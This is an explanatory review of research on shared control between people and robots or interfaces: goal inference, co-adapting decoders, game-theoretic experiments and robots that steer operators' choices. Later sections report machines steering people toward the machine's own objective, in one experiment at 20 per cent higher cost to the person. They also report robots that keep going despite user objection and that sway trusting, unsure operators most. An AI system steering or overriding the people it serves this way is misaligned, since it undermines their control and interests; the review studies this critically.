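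Under full machine control, 18 players followed the robot and 10 gave random input. One player first tried an old strategy and then "realized that I was not in control". Another found that the ball kept popping bubbles as long as any key was down. *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy* (2025) likewise found that people felt less in control of a robot arm as its assistance increased. Some players wrongly concluded that the program ignored them. Their keys still changed its estimate of the target, but they could not see this, so they left it out of their internal models.

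The program's goal inference, meanwhile, interpreted the keys exactly as before. If a player held the up key with no target in mind, the program counted every time step as further evidence that she wanted a bubble above the ball.

Random input did no harm in the game, because every bubble was worth ten points, and scores were highest in the condition where the inputs were least meaningful. If the operator wanted only one of two cups on a table, the same input could send the arm straight to the wrong one. A good score therefore doesn't show that the program has identified what the operator wants, unless the task includes goals that she would reject.

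The key presses alone don't prove that people changed their strategies, because a player who always steered towards the nearest bubble would press different keys if the assistance had already moved the ball. The answers about random and minimal input are harder to explain that way, but they come from a small group, mostly students aged 18 to 24, describing their own behaviour afterwards. Aronson and Short also caution that the task was simple enough to work out within minutes, and that people may adapt less readily to more complex systems. In a second experiment, they found that people could learn to pick up cups even when the assistance pulled the arm elsewhere.

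### Learning the task and learning the assistance

An operator who improves with assistance switched on may be getting better at the task or better at using the assistance. An assistance-off test can distinguish the two. If people who practised with assistance do better in this test than people who practised without it, the assistance has helped them learn the task. If they do well only with the assistance on, they have mostly learned to use it. The bubble study isolates the effect of the assistance differently, by keeping the task the same and changing only the blend weight. However, it compares strategies and provides little evidence about how people's skill develops over time.

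In *Human adaptation to human–robot shared control*, Amirshirzad, Kumru and Öztop (2019) tracked 20 participants' learning over four days. The participants used a robot arm to tilt a tray and bring a ball to a chosen position. In one condition, the robot only carried out their commands. In the other, it also estimated the intended position and added its own commands. A project summary on CORDIS, the European Union's database of research projects, describes the combined command as a weighted average, like the blend in the two-cup example.

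Nobody told the participants the robot's role. After a short learning phase, they performed significantly better when the robot shared control, and they learned faster. This is surprising because the robot's behaviour changed with its goal estimate, which should have made it harder to predict. The robot inferred the target from the ball's path, according to Amirshirzad's (2017) master's thesis, which appears to cover the same experiment. The robot's own commands helped shape that path, so each estimate partly reflected earlier ones. Javdani and colleagues avoid this problem by using only the operator's inputs.

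The participants may have learned faster with the robot's help because the combined system was easier to control, or because the help gave them more successful attempts from which to learn how the ball behaves. The steeper learning curve fits both explanations. The operators were probably doing more than watching. In an earlier experiment with the ball-balancing system, Amirshirzad, Kaya and Oztop found that person and robot together did the task more effectively than either did alone (*Synergistic human-robot shared control via human goal estimation*).

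How long operators need to train is hard to establish. In *Learning effects in variable autonomy human-robot systems*, Chiou, Talha and Stolkin (2019) had 20 people search for a victim with a simulated mobile robot. They could steer with a joystick or click on a destination and let the robot drive there, so control was traded rather than blended. For ten of them, only the operator could switch between the two modes, and for the other ten the program could switch as well. Everyone trained for 20 to 25 minutes and had to complete an obstacle course without a collision before driving the same route five times.

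Both groups were faster on the fifth run than on the first. After about 75 minutes, they were still slower than an expert, who was one of the experimenters, and the researchers concluded that performance had not levelled off. The comparison uses only one expert run in each condition, but other evidence supports this conclusion. In a 2015 study the researchers cite, people who drove a remote robot through a gap were still improving after an hour. In the tests of Adaptor by Liu and colleagues, people became much better at manual control after the first 30 minutes. An experiment that trains people for ten minutes can therefore make assistance look more valuable than it would be to a practised operator.

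The evidence that people learned how the switching program behaved is weaker. Operators in that group switched modes less often by the fifth run, which the researchers took as a possible sign that they had learned to rely on the program. The drop was significant only in a one-tailed test, which looks for a change in one predicted direction. The expert also switched more often than these operators on their last run, so less switching does not necessarily mean more skill.

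On the fifth run, the same group did better at a distracting side task (judging whether two rotated shapes matched) than when they had done it without driving. The other group showed no such gain, but the difference between the groups was not significant. The clearest result is that driving time fell in both groups. Familiarity with the controls and the route could explain this.

In *Task-Based Hybrid Shared Control for Training Through Forceful Interaction*, Fitzsimons, Kalinowska and colleagues (2019) come closest to separating the two kinds of learning. Their robot evaluates each of the user's movements as she makes it, allows those that serve the task, and cancels the rest with an equal and opposite force. It never supplies the right movement itself, so a passive user fails.

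In two experiments with a total of 68 people, training with this robot improved skill and short-term retention more than unassisted practice did. The researchers tested retention a week after training and compared success with the robot's interventions on and off. The benefit therefore wasn't limited to the time people spent using the robot. The robot also intervened less often as people performed better, even though it kept no record of their skill.

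This result does not hold for assistance in general. Fitzsimons and colleagues review earlier work in which physical guidance interfered with learning or led people to "slack", meaning that they put in less effort because the robot was doing the work. They argue that people must produce movements themselves to learn how to correct them. A robot arm that completes an operator's reach may therefore improve her immediate performance but teach her little about reaching. *Shared Autonomy for Proximal Teaching* (2025) proposes using shared control to find out which parts of a task a learner would benefit most from practising.

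### Exploratory inputs

To learn a forward model, people have to try movements whose results they cannot yet predict. Pierella and colleagues found that their simulated learners needed some random variation. Learning could get stuck on a poor solution if there was too little, while too much obscured the corrections. An operator new to a robot arm may likewise push the stick to see what happens. One participant in Aronson and Short's cup experiment reported moving the arm around first to understand how it responded.

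Standard goal inference does not account for inputs meant only to test the arm. Suppose an operator wants the right cup but first pushes left twice to see how the arm responds. The program then assigns the left cup a probability of 0.94. When she pushes right to reach her cup, the arm moves at +0.20 instead of the +0.80 it would have moved at without the test. She may wrongly conclude that the arm responds weakly to rightward input. Aronson and Short cite earlier work showing that misreading an operator's input in this way can make some assistance systems fail completely.

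A machine that stores what the operator does can mistake test pushes for part of a task and carry that mistake into later sessions. SARI, for example, could record an operator's test pushes as part of the way she reaches for a cup. Aronson and Short also mention a 2021 system that adds a new task when the user's behaviour poorly matches the known ones. Test pushes could cause such a mismatch.

One remedy would be to give the program a third possibility, "no goal yet", under which left and right pushes are equally likely. If all three possibilities start with equal probability, two pushes left raise the probability of the left cup to only 0.69 and leave "no goal yet" at 0.27. But an operator who did want the left cup would get weaker help. If the program adds no motion for "no goal yet", its assistance after two pushes is 0.65 instead of 0.88.

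The operator could also try out the arm with the assistance switched off, which would prevent the misreading altogether. But she would then build an internal model of the unassisted arm and have to revise it once the assistance came on.

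## When both adapt at the same time

With practice, an operator can in principle finish learning how a fixed program behaves, but in mutual adaptation the program keeps changing in response to her.

A small model illustrates the arithmetic of two learners, though it does not describe any real system. Suppose a robot arm has a new, heavier gripper and stops 10 centimetres short of every cup. The operator learns to push further, and the machine learns to add more motion. After each attempt, the operator's learned correction grows by a fraction a of the remaining error, and the machine's grows by a fraction b:

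operator's correction ← operator's correction + a × error

machine's correction ← machine's correction + b × error

The arm's movement includes both corrections, so each attempt changes the error as follows:

new error = (1 − a − b) × old error

The error shrinks towards zero if a + b is between 0 and 2, and disappears in one step if a + b = 1.

### Stability

Two learners can be unstable together even if each is stable alone. Suppose the operator has a rate of 1.1, so she overcorrects slightly. If the machine does not learn, each attempt multiplies the error by −0.1, so the arm goes from 10 centimetres short to 1 centimetre too far, then to 0.1 centimetres short. A machine with the same rate does equally well if the operator does not learn.

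If both learn at a rate of 1.1, the factor is 1 − 1.1 − 1.1 = −1.2. The arm goes from 10 centimetres short to 12 too far, then 14.4 short. The error keeps growing because each learner corrects for all of it, as if the other would not respond to it.

If both learners have rates below 1, the sum of their rates stays below the limit of 2, so instability in this version requires at least one of them to overcorrect. A delay makes instability more likely. If both learners respond to the error from one attempt earlier, the limit on a + b falls from 2 to 1. Two learners with rates of 0.6 are then unstable together, although either would be stable alone. Such delays are realistic. The armband decoder of Campbell and colleagues, for example, updated only once every ten seconds.

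### Division of effort

A stable pair can still divide the learning unevenly. With a = 0.1 and b = 0.4, the error halves at every attempt:

| Attempts | Remaining error (cm) | Operator's correction (cm) | Machine's correction (cm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 6 |
| 3 | 1.25 | 1.75 | 7 |
| Limit | 0 | 2 | 8 |

The machine learns four times as fast as the operator, so it supplies 80 per cent of the correction. After ten attempts the error is about 0.01 centimetres, but with the machine's correction switched off, the arm would stop 8 centimetres short. An operator who learned at the same rate without the machine would still be 3.5 centimetres short after ten attempts, but she would have learned 6.5 centimetres of correction herself instead of 2. The machine slows her learning by removing the error she learns from. An assistance-off test would show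 this, but joint performance does not.

People also try to save effort. In *A Framework to Describe, Analyze and Generate Interactive Motor Behaviors*, Jarrassé, Charalambous and Burdet (2012) give each partner in a physical task a cost function, a formula for the quantity it tries to keep low. For a person moving alone, the cost combines error and effort. With two partners, each one's role depends on whose error and effort it counts. Collaborators count their own and each other's. A pure assistant counts only its partner's, so nothing stops it from doing all the work. A teacher also counts its own effort, which gives it a reason to hold back and let the student try. Jarrassé and colleagues cite two decades of experience with rehabilitation robots, in which stroke patients improved only when they actively tried to move, not when they could rely on the robot to move their arm.

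Suppose that, to save effort, the operator in the gripper example drops a tenth of her correction after every attempt, while the machine drops nothing. Her correction peaks at about 1.5 centimetres after three attempts and then fades towards zero, while the machine's approaches the full 10. If the machine also drops a tenth of its correction each time, the operator settles at 1.7 centimetres and the machine at 6.7, leaving an error of 1.7. If the machine drops four-tenths, each supplies 3.3 centimetres and the error is 3.3. In this model, the operator keeps contributing when the machine also drops part of its correction, but some error remains.

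### The fixed-decoder result

Mutual adaptation can be unstable and can hide how little the operator has learned. In *Encoder-Decoder Optimization for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, Merel, Pianto and colleagues (2015) show that under certain assumptions the machine does not need to adapt, because mutual adaptation cannot outperform the best fixed decoder used by a fully trained person.

They describe the person and the decoder with two equations:

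yₜ = A xₜ + noise

x̂ₜ = F yₜ + G x̂ₜ₋₁

Here xₜ is the cursor position the user intends at time t, yₜ is the set of neural signals she produces, and x̂ₜ is the position the decoder gives the cursor. The matrix A is her encoder, which turns her intention into neural activity. F and G belong to the decoder, which combines the new signals with its previous output to smooth the movement. The mean squared error between x̂ₜ and xₜ measures performance.

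In the proof, mutual adaptation is a search. The user changes A to suit the current decoder, the decoder changes F and G to suit the current A, and these steps repeat. Wherever the search ends, the result is one combination of A, F and G. A computer can search the same combinations in advance and find the one with the lowest error. The designer then gives the user that F and G, and she learns the matching A. Mutual adaptation can't reach a combination with a lower error, because the computer's search already covered every combination it could reach.

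Without limits on A, the best encoder would have infinitely strong neural signals. Merel and colleagues therefore penalize strong signals. They also penalize patterns of activity that differ too much from the user's natural ones, because studies suggest that people have difficulty learning such patterns.

An example with invented numbers shows how a fixed decoder can even do better. A user moves a cursor sideways with her hand. The decoder can read either sideways hand movements, which produce a noisy signal, or up-and-down movements, which produce a clean one. The table gives the cursor error for each combination.

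| | Decoder reads sideways movement | Decoder reads up-and-down movement |
|---|---|---|
| User moves her hand sideways | 3 | 5 |
| User moves her hand up and down | 6 | 1 |

Most people would start by moving sideways, and with a decoder fitted to that habit, the error is 3. The error rises to 6 if only the user changes and to 5 if only the decoder changes, so a pair that adapts one step at a time and accepts only improvements stays at 3. If the designer gives the user the up-and-down decoder and leaves it fixed, the error starts at 5 and falls to 1 once the user learns to move up and down. The computer searches by Merel and colleagues did not get stuck this way. With up to 200 neural signals controlling three dimensions, they reached the same error from different random starting points, but a person who explores cautiously may not do as well.

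Merel and colleagues then had four people use a simulated interface. A camera tracked their body movements, which drove six noisy artificial neural signals. A decoder turned these signals into sideways cursor movements. In one condition, as in the example, the cleanest signal came from moving the right hand vertically. Each person used one decoder fitted to natural sideways movements and another calculated in advance as the best match for the signals. After a few minutes of free practice with each, people nearly always reached targets faster with the calculated decoder. In one of the three conditions, two participants gained little, because their natural movements already produced the cleaner signal.

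The experiment showed that people can quickly learn an unintuitive decoder when it controls one dimension. However, both decoders were fixed, so the experiment did not compare the calculated decoder with one that adapted alongside the user. The claim that mutual adaptation cannot do better depends on the proof and its assumptions.

### Reasons to adapt anyway

The proof assumes that the designer can find the best decoder, that the user is trying to minimize the same error, and that the designer knows what the user can learn. Merel and colleagues acknowledge that finding the best decoder may be too hard and that the user's aims and limits may be unknown. They point out that mutual adaptation faces the same problems, because an update rule also depends on assumptions about the user, even if the designer never writes them down. That is fair, but an adaptive decoder can at least use evidence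 that was unavailable at the start. If the user turns out to be unable to make a movement reliably, the decoder can stop depending on it.

The best decoder also changes when the signals drift. In the gripper model, suppose the required correction grows by 1 centimetre with every attempt. The error, measured before each new correction, settles at 1 / (a + b) centimetres. An operator who learns alone at a rate of 0.1 ends up 10 centimetres behind, but if the machine also learns, at a rate of 0.4, the gap falls to 2 centimetres. A fixed correction from the machine, however good at first, would leave her 10 centimetres behind in the long run.

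How long learning takes also matters. The result compares performance after all learning has finished, but someone with a new prosthesis has to use it while she is still learning. She may also settle on a way of controlling it that works but is far from the best.

De Santis (2021), in *A Framework for Optimizing Co-adaptation in Body-Machine Interfaces*, simulated learners with this problem. As in the study by Pierella and colleagues, the interface turned eight body signals into two cursor coordinates, which left many body movements with no effect on the cursor. The user's reward for a movement was the share of it that reached the cursor:

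r = ‖Bq‖² / ‖q‖²

In this formula, q is the vector of body signals and B is the interface's mapping. The user learned to repeat movements with high rewards. The interface had no information about the task and shifted B towards the two directions in which the user's movements varied most. The simulations paired 20 learning rates for the user with 20 for the interface, all ranging from 0.0001 to 0.1 per sample. Each pair ran for 40,000 samples, or roughly 10 to 15 minutes of use.

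A useful measure of the outcome is the angle between the user's main directions of movement and the directions the interface responds to, which is zero if the two match perfectly. With a fixed interface, the angle stayed at 40 degrees or more on average, because the simulated users made smooth, connected movements and explored only part of what was possible. When the interface also learned, the angle averaged 11.5 degrees, and about 1 degree when the user and interface learned at the same rate.

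An interface that adapted quickly did poorly when paired with a user who adapted slowly, and rates that were too high made the pair unstable. De Santis recommends a rate of about 0.001 for the interface, which gives it a memory of roughly 20 seconds at 50 samples per second. It is less clear whether equal rates are generally best. De Santis notes that earlier work by Igual and colleagues on muscle-signal control found unequal rates more likely to lead to stability.

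De Santis presents the simulations as empirical proof that mutual adaptation is better than user learning alone. This does not contradict Merel and colleagues, because neither of their main conditions held. The fixed interface came from a person's spontaneous arm movements and was not the best possible, and the simulated users never fully learned it. The simulations also measured how much of the user's movement reached the cursor rather than task accuracy.

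In De Santis's simulations, users generally changed their movements more when the interface was adapting than when it was fixed, so a learning machine need not reduce the user's learning. The user's movements and the interface's mapping have to match in this model, so adaptation by one can't replace adaptation by the other. In the gripper model, either partner can make the correction, and the faster learner makes most of it.

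De Santis and Mussa-Ivaldi (2020) tested the same kind of interface with people in an earlier experiment, *Guiding functional reorganization of motor redundancy using a body-machine interface*. Twenty volunteers moved a cursor with their arms for 18 minutes. Ten used a fixed mapping based on their own spontaneous movements. The other ten began with such a mapping, which then adapted to their recent movements with a memory of about a minute.

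Both groups became faster at reaching targets, with no significant difference between them. By the end, the adaptive group was more accurate, measured by the cursor's distance from the target after two seconds. This was true even when the cursor was hidden during those two seconds, so these participants had learned to predict where their movements would put it. In the adaptive group, the share of movement that reached the cursor rose from 43 to 74 per cent. In the fixed group, it rose from 48 to 58 per cent, which was not significant.

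The advantage did not carry over to a new task. When participants followed a moving target, with both groups' mappings now fixed, the average error was 1.4 centimetres in each group. The study also does not show whether the adaptive group had done better because its mapping kept changing or because it ended up with a better mapping. Giving new participants the final adapted mapping, held fixed, would help separate these explanations and come closer to testing Merel and colleagues' claim.

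### When the machine has a different objective

In the cases so far, the operator and the machine have been reducing the same error or improving the match between them. A machine can also have objectives that partly conflict with the operator's, such as saving battery power when she wants to move quickly. There may then be no outcome that is best for both, and the outcome they reach can depend on how each responds to the other.

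Game theory offers several ways to predict the outcome. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of actions from which neither side can lower its cost by changing only its own action. In the hand-movement table, the combinations with errors of 3 and 1 are both Nash equilibria, even though the user and decoder share an objective. In a Stackelberg equilibrium, a leader knows how a follower will respond to each action and chooses the one that gives the leader the lowest cost after that response.

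Chasnov, Ratliff and Burden (2023), in *Human adaptation to adaptive machines converges to game-theoretic equilibria*, tested such predictions in three online experiments, each with 20 new participants. The person moved a cursor left or right to choose a number h between −1 and 1, while the machine chose a number m. A bar on the screen showed the person's cost, and the instructions were to keep the bar as small as possible. Participants could not see the machine's number. The two costs were:

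person's cost = ½h² + (7/30)m² − (1/3)hm + (2/15)h − (22/75)m + 12/125

machine's cost = ½m² + h² − hm

The person's cost is zero when h = 0.1 and m = 0.7, and the machine's cost is zero when both numbers are zero. Neither can reach zero cost on its own, because each controls only one number.

To find the Nash equilibrium, treat the other side's number as fixed. The person's cost is lowest when its derivative with respect to h is zero:

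h − (1/3)m + 2/15 = 0, so h = (1/3)m − 2/15

For the machine, the derivative with respect to m is m − h, so its best choice is m = h. Putting this into the person's equation gives (2/3)h = −2/15, so h and m are both −0.2.

In the Stackelberg equilibrium with the person as leader, she takes into account that the machine will respond with m = h. Her cost then depends only on h:

(2/5)h² − (4/25)h + 12/125

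This is lowest at h = 0.2, so m is also 0.2. Moving right is now worthwhile because it brings the machine's number closer to the 0.7 she prefers. The table gives the costs, calculated from the two cost functions, at these points and at two other outcomes of the experiments.

| Outcome | h | m | Person's cost | Machine's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | −0.2 | −0.2 | 0.144 | 0.020 |
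| Stackelberg equilibrium, person leading | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.080 | 0.020 |
| Each side correctly anticipates the other's responses | 0.28 | 0.37 | 0.060 | 0.043 |
| Machine's optimum | 0 | 0 | 0.096 | 0 |

The cost functions and the person's instructions stayed the same throughout. Only the machine's learning rule differed between the experiments.

### Learning to follow

In the first experiment, the machine moved its number towards the person's 60 times a second:

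m ← m − α(m − h)

Each person played 14 trials of 40 seconds, two at each of seven values of the learning rate α. At a rate of 1, the machine copied the person's number immediately. At a rate of 0, the experimenters held m at −0.2.

People's choices shifted from the Nash equilibrium at the machine's lowest adaptation rate to the Stackelberg equilibrium at its highest. At both extremes, their average choice did not differ significantly from the predicted one. When the machine responds at once, a person can learn by trying different moves how each one changes the bar, including the effect of the machine's response, whereas when it responds slowly, she sees the bar change as if m were fixed.

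A faster-learning machine therefore helped the person, reducing her predicted cost from 0.144 to 0.080 while the machine's stayed at 0.020. The result at the Nash end is weaker evidence about mutual adaptation than it may seem, because the machine was not learning there and the trials only tested whether people could find the best response to a constant.

Chasnov and colleagues point out that the shift would not have happened if people had also been making small adjustments based on the machine's current number, because two such learners would have reached the same Nash equilibrium in this game regardless of how fast each adjusted. People instead took account of how the machine's number changed with theirs.

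### Learning the person's response

The second experiment let the machine learn a rule for responding to the person. The rule had the form m = Lh plus a constant, where L is the strength of the response. Trials came in pairs, with a slightly different constant in each. From the two results, the machine estimated how much the person's number changed when its own changed:

estimated response = (change in h) / (change in m)

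The machine then set L to the best value for a person who responds in that way, and repeated the process over ten pairs of trials. It started with L = 1, for which the predicted human response is −0.2. The best reply to that response is L = (1 + 0.4) / (1 + 0.2), or about 1.17. But changing L gave the person a reason to respond differently, so the machine's estimate was immediately out of date. In theory, the process settles at L ≈ 1.35 and a human response of about −0.54, where each side's expectation of the other is correct.

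By the end, the measured responses on both sides matched these values. The numbers that people and the machine chose had moved in the predicted direction but fell significantly short of the predicted point. The person's predicted cost falls from 0.080 to 0.060 over the process, while the machine's rises from 0.020 to 0.043. Modelling the person left the machine worse off because its rule treated her response as fixed at each step, when she was adapting to the machine.

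### Learning from its own cost

In the third experiment, the machine again responded with m = Lh, but it did not estimate the person's response. It tried two slightly different values of L in a pair of trials, compared its own cost in each, and changed L in the direction that lowered the cost. The person adapted to each new rule, and the machine's measured cost included the effect of her adaptation.

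For any L, theory predicts that the person will choose:

h = (22L − 10) / (35L² − 50L + 75)

The outcomes for several values of L show why the machine's learning moves it in the direction it does:

| L | Person's choice h | Machine's number m | Person's cost | Machine's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.080 | 0.020 |
| 0.8 | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.089 | 0.009 |
| 0.6 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.095 | 0.002 |
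| 5/11 | 0 | 0 | 0.096 | 0 |

The machine's cost falls as L falls, until it reaches its minimum at L = 5/11. At that point, a small move to the right directly raises the person's cost at a rate of 2/15, but it also raises m, which lowers her cost at a rate of (5/11) × (22/75), or 2/15. The two effects cancel, and any larger move in either direction raises her total cost, so staying at zero is the best she can do under this rule.

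It is also the worst rule for her among rules of the form m = Lh. Whatever L is, she can get a cost of 0.096 by choosing zero, because the machine's number is then zero too. For every other value of L, she can get a lower cost by choosing a nonzero number. Game theorists call the outcome a reverse Stackelberg equilibrium, in which the leader commits to a rule for responding to the follower instead of to a single action.

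Over ten pairs of trials, people's choices moved from the starting point at 0.2 to near zero. The machine achieved its objective while raising the person's predicted cost by 20 per cent, although she responded sensibly throughout. The display showed the square root of the cost, so the bar would have grown by only about 10 per cent over the 20 trials. Her cost was still lower than at the Nash equilibrium in the first experiment, so whether the machine's learning harmed her depends on whether the baseline is that equilibrium or the starting point.

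There is good evidence that the machine moved people away from the starting point, but weaker evidence that it brought them all the way to its optimum. The difference between the final choices and zero narrowly missed significance (p = 0.07), and L had not quite reached 5/11. The reported t value and effect size also imply a sample of about nine people, not 20, because in tests of this kind t equals the effect size multiplied by the square root of the sample size. This may be a reporting error, but a smaller sample would make a remaining gap harder to detect.

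Repeat experiments support the general result. The machine also reached its optimum when it began with L = 0, and it steered people towards other points when the experimenters moved the optimum. All three learning rules produced similar shifts when the cost functions had different shapes.

This machine only needed to vary its rule and measure its own cost. It had no estimate of how readily the person would change goals, which some robots use to plan. A designer could use the same method to help people by choosing the machine's objective well. If the machine's optimum were the person's own, at h = 0.1 and m = 0.7, she would have no reason to move away from it under any value of L. But the designer would need to know what the person wants, which Merel and colleagues warn may be unknown.

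The experiments were also much simpler than steering a robot. People controlled one number for 10 to 14 minutes, in trials of 20 or 40 seconds, and the experimenters decided what they should minimize. An operator steering an arm has several dimensions to control and aims of her own. She can also see the arm move, whereas the participants saw only a bar. Seeing the arm might help her notice that the machine's response has changed, but the experiments did not test this.

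## Machines that steer the operator's choices

In the last of Chasnov and colleagues' experiments, the machine shifted people's choices by trial and error. A robot can also plan how to shift them if it has a model of how readily people change their goals.

Nikolaidis, Hsu and colleagues (2017), in *Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation in Shared Autonomy*, built a program that can steer the choices of a person using a joystick to direct a robot arm towards one of two bottles. People sometimes choose badly, for example by picking an unstable grasp or stacking a heavy item on a fragile one, but many assistance programs, including that of Javdani and colleagues, assume that the operator's goal is correct. Here the designers specify in advance which bottle is better, perhaps because the other is too heavy. If the operator heads for the worse bottle, the robot can follow her or move towards the better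 one, which may lead her to change her mind.

### The adaptability model

The program estimates two things about the operator that it cannot observe: her current goal and her adaptability. It infers the goal from her joystick inputs with Bayes' rule, as in the standard algorithm, but here the goal can change during the task. Adaptability, written α, is the probability that she switches to the goal the robot is moving towards:

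P(operator switches to the robot's goal) = α

P(operator keeps her own goal) = 1 − α

An operator with α = 0 never switches, and one with α = 1 switches at the first disagreement. The model assumes that α stays the same throughout the task.

The operator can't observe the robot's goal either, so she has to guess it from the arm's movements. The model assumes she has bounded memory and uses only the last k movements. *Planning with Verbal Communication for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2017) makes the same assumption about a person carrying a table with a robot, on the grounds that people have little time to think in a fast-paced task. In the bottle task, k is 1. If the arm moves right, the operator infers that it is heading for the right bottle. If it moves straight ahead, it could be heading for either bottle, and her chance of switching is halved. With α = 0.75, the chance is 0.75 after a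 movement to the right and 0.375 after one straight ahead.

The last part of Nikolaidis and colleagues' model is a penalty for each step in which the robot appears to be heading for a different goal from the operator's. Two partners who push a table in opposite directions make no progress, so a table-carrying robot that tries to finish quickly has to give way to a partner who refuses to change. The bottle task lacks this check because the joystick only sends input to the program, which controls all the robot's movement. In effect, the operator's blend weight is 0, although the program copies her commands when it is confident that they share a goal. Without the penalty, the program would consider only the value of the bottles and always go to the better one, whatever she did.

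The program then works out which movement gives the highest expected total reward for every combination of its estimates. It considers five possible values of α, two goals and 52 observable states, which makes 520 combinations.

### Insisting and yielding

The better bottle is worth 11 points and the other 10, and each step of clear disagreement subtracts 0.32 points. Insisting on the better bottle therefore gains 1 point, and about three steps of disagreement cancel that gain (1 / 0.32 = 3.1).

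On a long enough path, an operator with adaptability α takes an average of 1/α steps to switch. If α is 0.5, she takes two steps, so insisting yields 11 − 0.64 = 10.36 points, more than the 10 for following her. If α is 0.25, she takes four steps, and insisting yields only 9.72. The two choices break even at α = 0.32. This calculation treats α as known and leaves out discounting, which makes later rewards count for slightly less.

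In practice, the program has to learn α from how the operator responds. Suppose it starts with all five values equally likely, the arm moves clearly to the right, and her next input shows plainly whether she has switched. Bayes' rule then gives these probabilities:

| Operator's response | α = 0 | α = 0.25 | α = 0.5 | α = 0.75 | α = 1 | Average α |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
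| Keeps her goal once | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Keeps her goal twice | 0.53 | 0.30 | 0.13 | 0.03 | 0 | 0.17 |
| Switches at once | 0 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.75 |

The robot therefore tends to pursue its own goal at first, then continues if the operator seems adaptable and gives way if she seems stubborn. Starting by moving straight ahead incurs a small penalty of 0.16, because an operator who thinks the arm is equally likely to be heading for either bottle counts as half in disagreement.

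By the same arithmetic, she can change the robot's course only if she resists early enough. With three steps left to the better bottle, insisting against someone who will never switch loses the robot 0.96 points, less than the 1 point it gains, so it carries on even if it is certain that she objects. In simulations by Nikolaidis and colleagues, this happened with some completely stubborn simulated users who pushed straight ahead at first. By the time the program identified them as stubborn, the arm was close to its own goal and kept going.

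The robot's behaviour depends heavily on the size of the penalty, which Nikolaidis (2017) varied in simulation in his doctoral thesis, *Mathematical Models of Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration*. The robot always ignored the user when the penalty was weaker than 0.32, and nearly always followed the user when it was 0.45 or more. These thresholds correspond to 3.1 and 2.2 steps' worth of disagreement, and the value used in the experiment was at the edge of the range between them. Nikolaidis suggests varying the penalty over the course of the task, or estimating the user's trust directly instead of using disagreement as a proxy for it.

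### The bottle experiment

Nikolaidis and colleagues tested the program with 51 people, each of whom worked with one of three robots. One always went to its own goal, one steered people as described above, and one followed the person's choice. After two practice sessions, each participant chose which bottle to take first. The experimenters then made the other bottle the better one, and the participant did the task three times.

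| Robot | Participants | Changed to the other bottle at least once | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always goes to its own goal | 18 | Not applicable | Significantly lower than for the steering robot |
| Steers | 16 | 12 | 3.94 out of 5 |
| Follows | 17 | 2 | Highest, but not significantly higher than for the steering robot |

This is good evidence that the robot's movements changed people's choices. Only one of the people who changed bottles with the steering robot gave a reason unrelated to its behaviour. Nine of the 16 directed it to the other bottle in the final trial, so three others had switched and then gone back to their original choice.

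The experiment provides much less evidence that steering helps people. Only the program made one bottle more valuable, by assigning 11 points to whichever one the participant had not chosen. The reported performance improvement therefore means that the arm more often ended up at the bottle the participant had initially rejected. Participants could not have discovered that the robot's choice was better, and following it did not save any of them from dropping a heavy bottle.

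The study could easily have missed a moderate difference in trust, because the two groups had 16 and 17 people. The experimenters told both groups that the robot had "a mind of its own" and might not follow their inputs. According to the paper's description, they did not warn the group whose robot always went to its own goal. Some of that group's lower trust may have come from surprise at being ignored, and people may react less calmly to a steering robot if they have not been warned. Trust also does not show whether people judged the robot correctly.

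Later work has extended the model, with less testing on people. In *Mutual Adaptation in Human-Robot Co-Transportation with Human Preference Uncertainty* (2025), a robot and a simulated person carry an object together, and the model includes a setting for how sensitive the person's stubbornness is. In all four simulated environments, the method achieved a lower value of the objective that the robot's planner minimizes than always letting the person lead. At one setting, the robot got the simulated person to adopt the robot's initial path in every environment.

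### Who changes goals

Nikolaidis also studied adaptability in online experiments in which people helped a simulated robot turn a table and carry it through a door. The robot's preferred direction left it facing the door, so that it could see the exit. Forty-six people initially preferred the other direction. Of those who worked with the steering robot, 57 per cent ended up using the robot's preferred direction, compared with 26 per cent of those who first swapped roles with the robot, a training method in which the robot learns the person's preference.

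The program can misclassify how adaptable a person is. In a pilot study with 30 people, where the program had a memory of one step, person and robot sometimes switched direction at the same moment, and the person then switched back. Because the robot had used the person's original direction one step earlier, the program counted this return as following the robot, when the person was really being stubborn. This back-and-forth occurred in 23 per cent of cases. Nikolaidis used a memory of three steps in the main experiment, which let the program detect the pattern.

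In another experiment, 43 people carried the table in two rounds, and the program discarded its estimate of their adaptability between rounds. In the first round, 47 per cent followed the robot's preference, and all of them did so again in the second. Only 13 per cent of those who refused at first changed their minds. After the robot gave way to them, their trust in it had risen, but so had their confidence in doing the task their own way.

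People who trusted the robot more at the start and had less confidence in themselves were more likely to follow it. Neither measure shows whether a person's own plan is bad. A robot that steers people according to their adaptability will therefore have the most influence over trusting and unsure operators, including those whose own plans were good.

Following the robot in one task also did not reliably predict following it in another. After the table task, people had to pass the robot in a hallway. Of those who had refused to adapt with the table, 79 per cent refused again, but only half of those who had adapted with the table adapted again in the hallway. A program that carried its estimate of α from one task to the next would often be wrong about people who had adapted in the first.

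### Influence over repeated encounters

People may also become less adaptable as they learn what a robot does. Sagheb, Mun and colleagues (2022) tested this with simulated driving in *Towards Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction*. Participants drove their own cars next to an autonomous one and did not share its controls. They earned points for making progress along the road, while the autonomous car's program gained reward by slowing them down without a collision.

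The program treated each encounter as a Stackelberg game, with the car as leader. For instance, the car might merge in front of a driver because the program predicted that she would brake. The program assumed that drivers would always respond in the same way.

Each participant encountered the autonomous car 36 times, 12 times each on a highway, at an intersection and at a roundabout. Forty-five people took part online, watching the start of each encounter and then choosing whether to yield or pass. Another ten used a steering wheel and pedals. These ten first practised without the autonomous car until they reached expert-level scores, to keep general driving practice from affecting the results.

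The car's influence faded over repeated encounters. Online participants passed it significantly more often in the last encounter than in the first, except at the roundabout, where few had yielded even at the start. The ten drivers at the wheel got significantly further by the end in all three settings, having learned to anticipate and avoid the car's manoeuvres.

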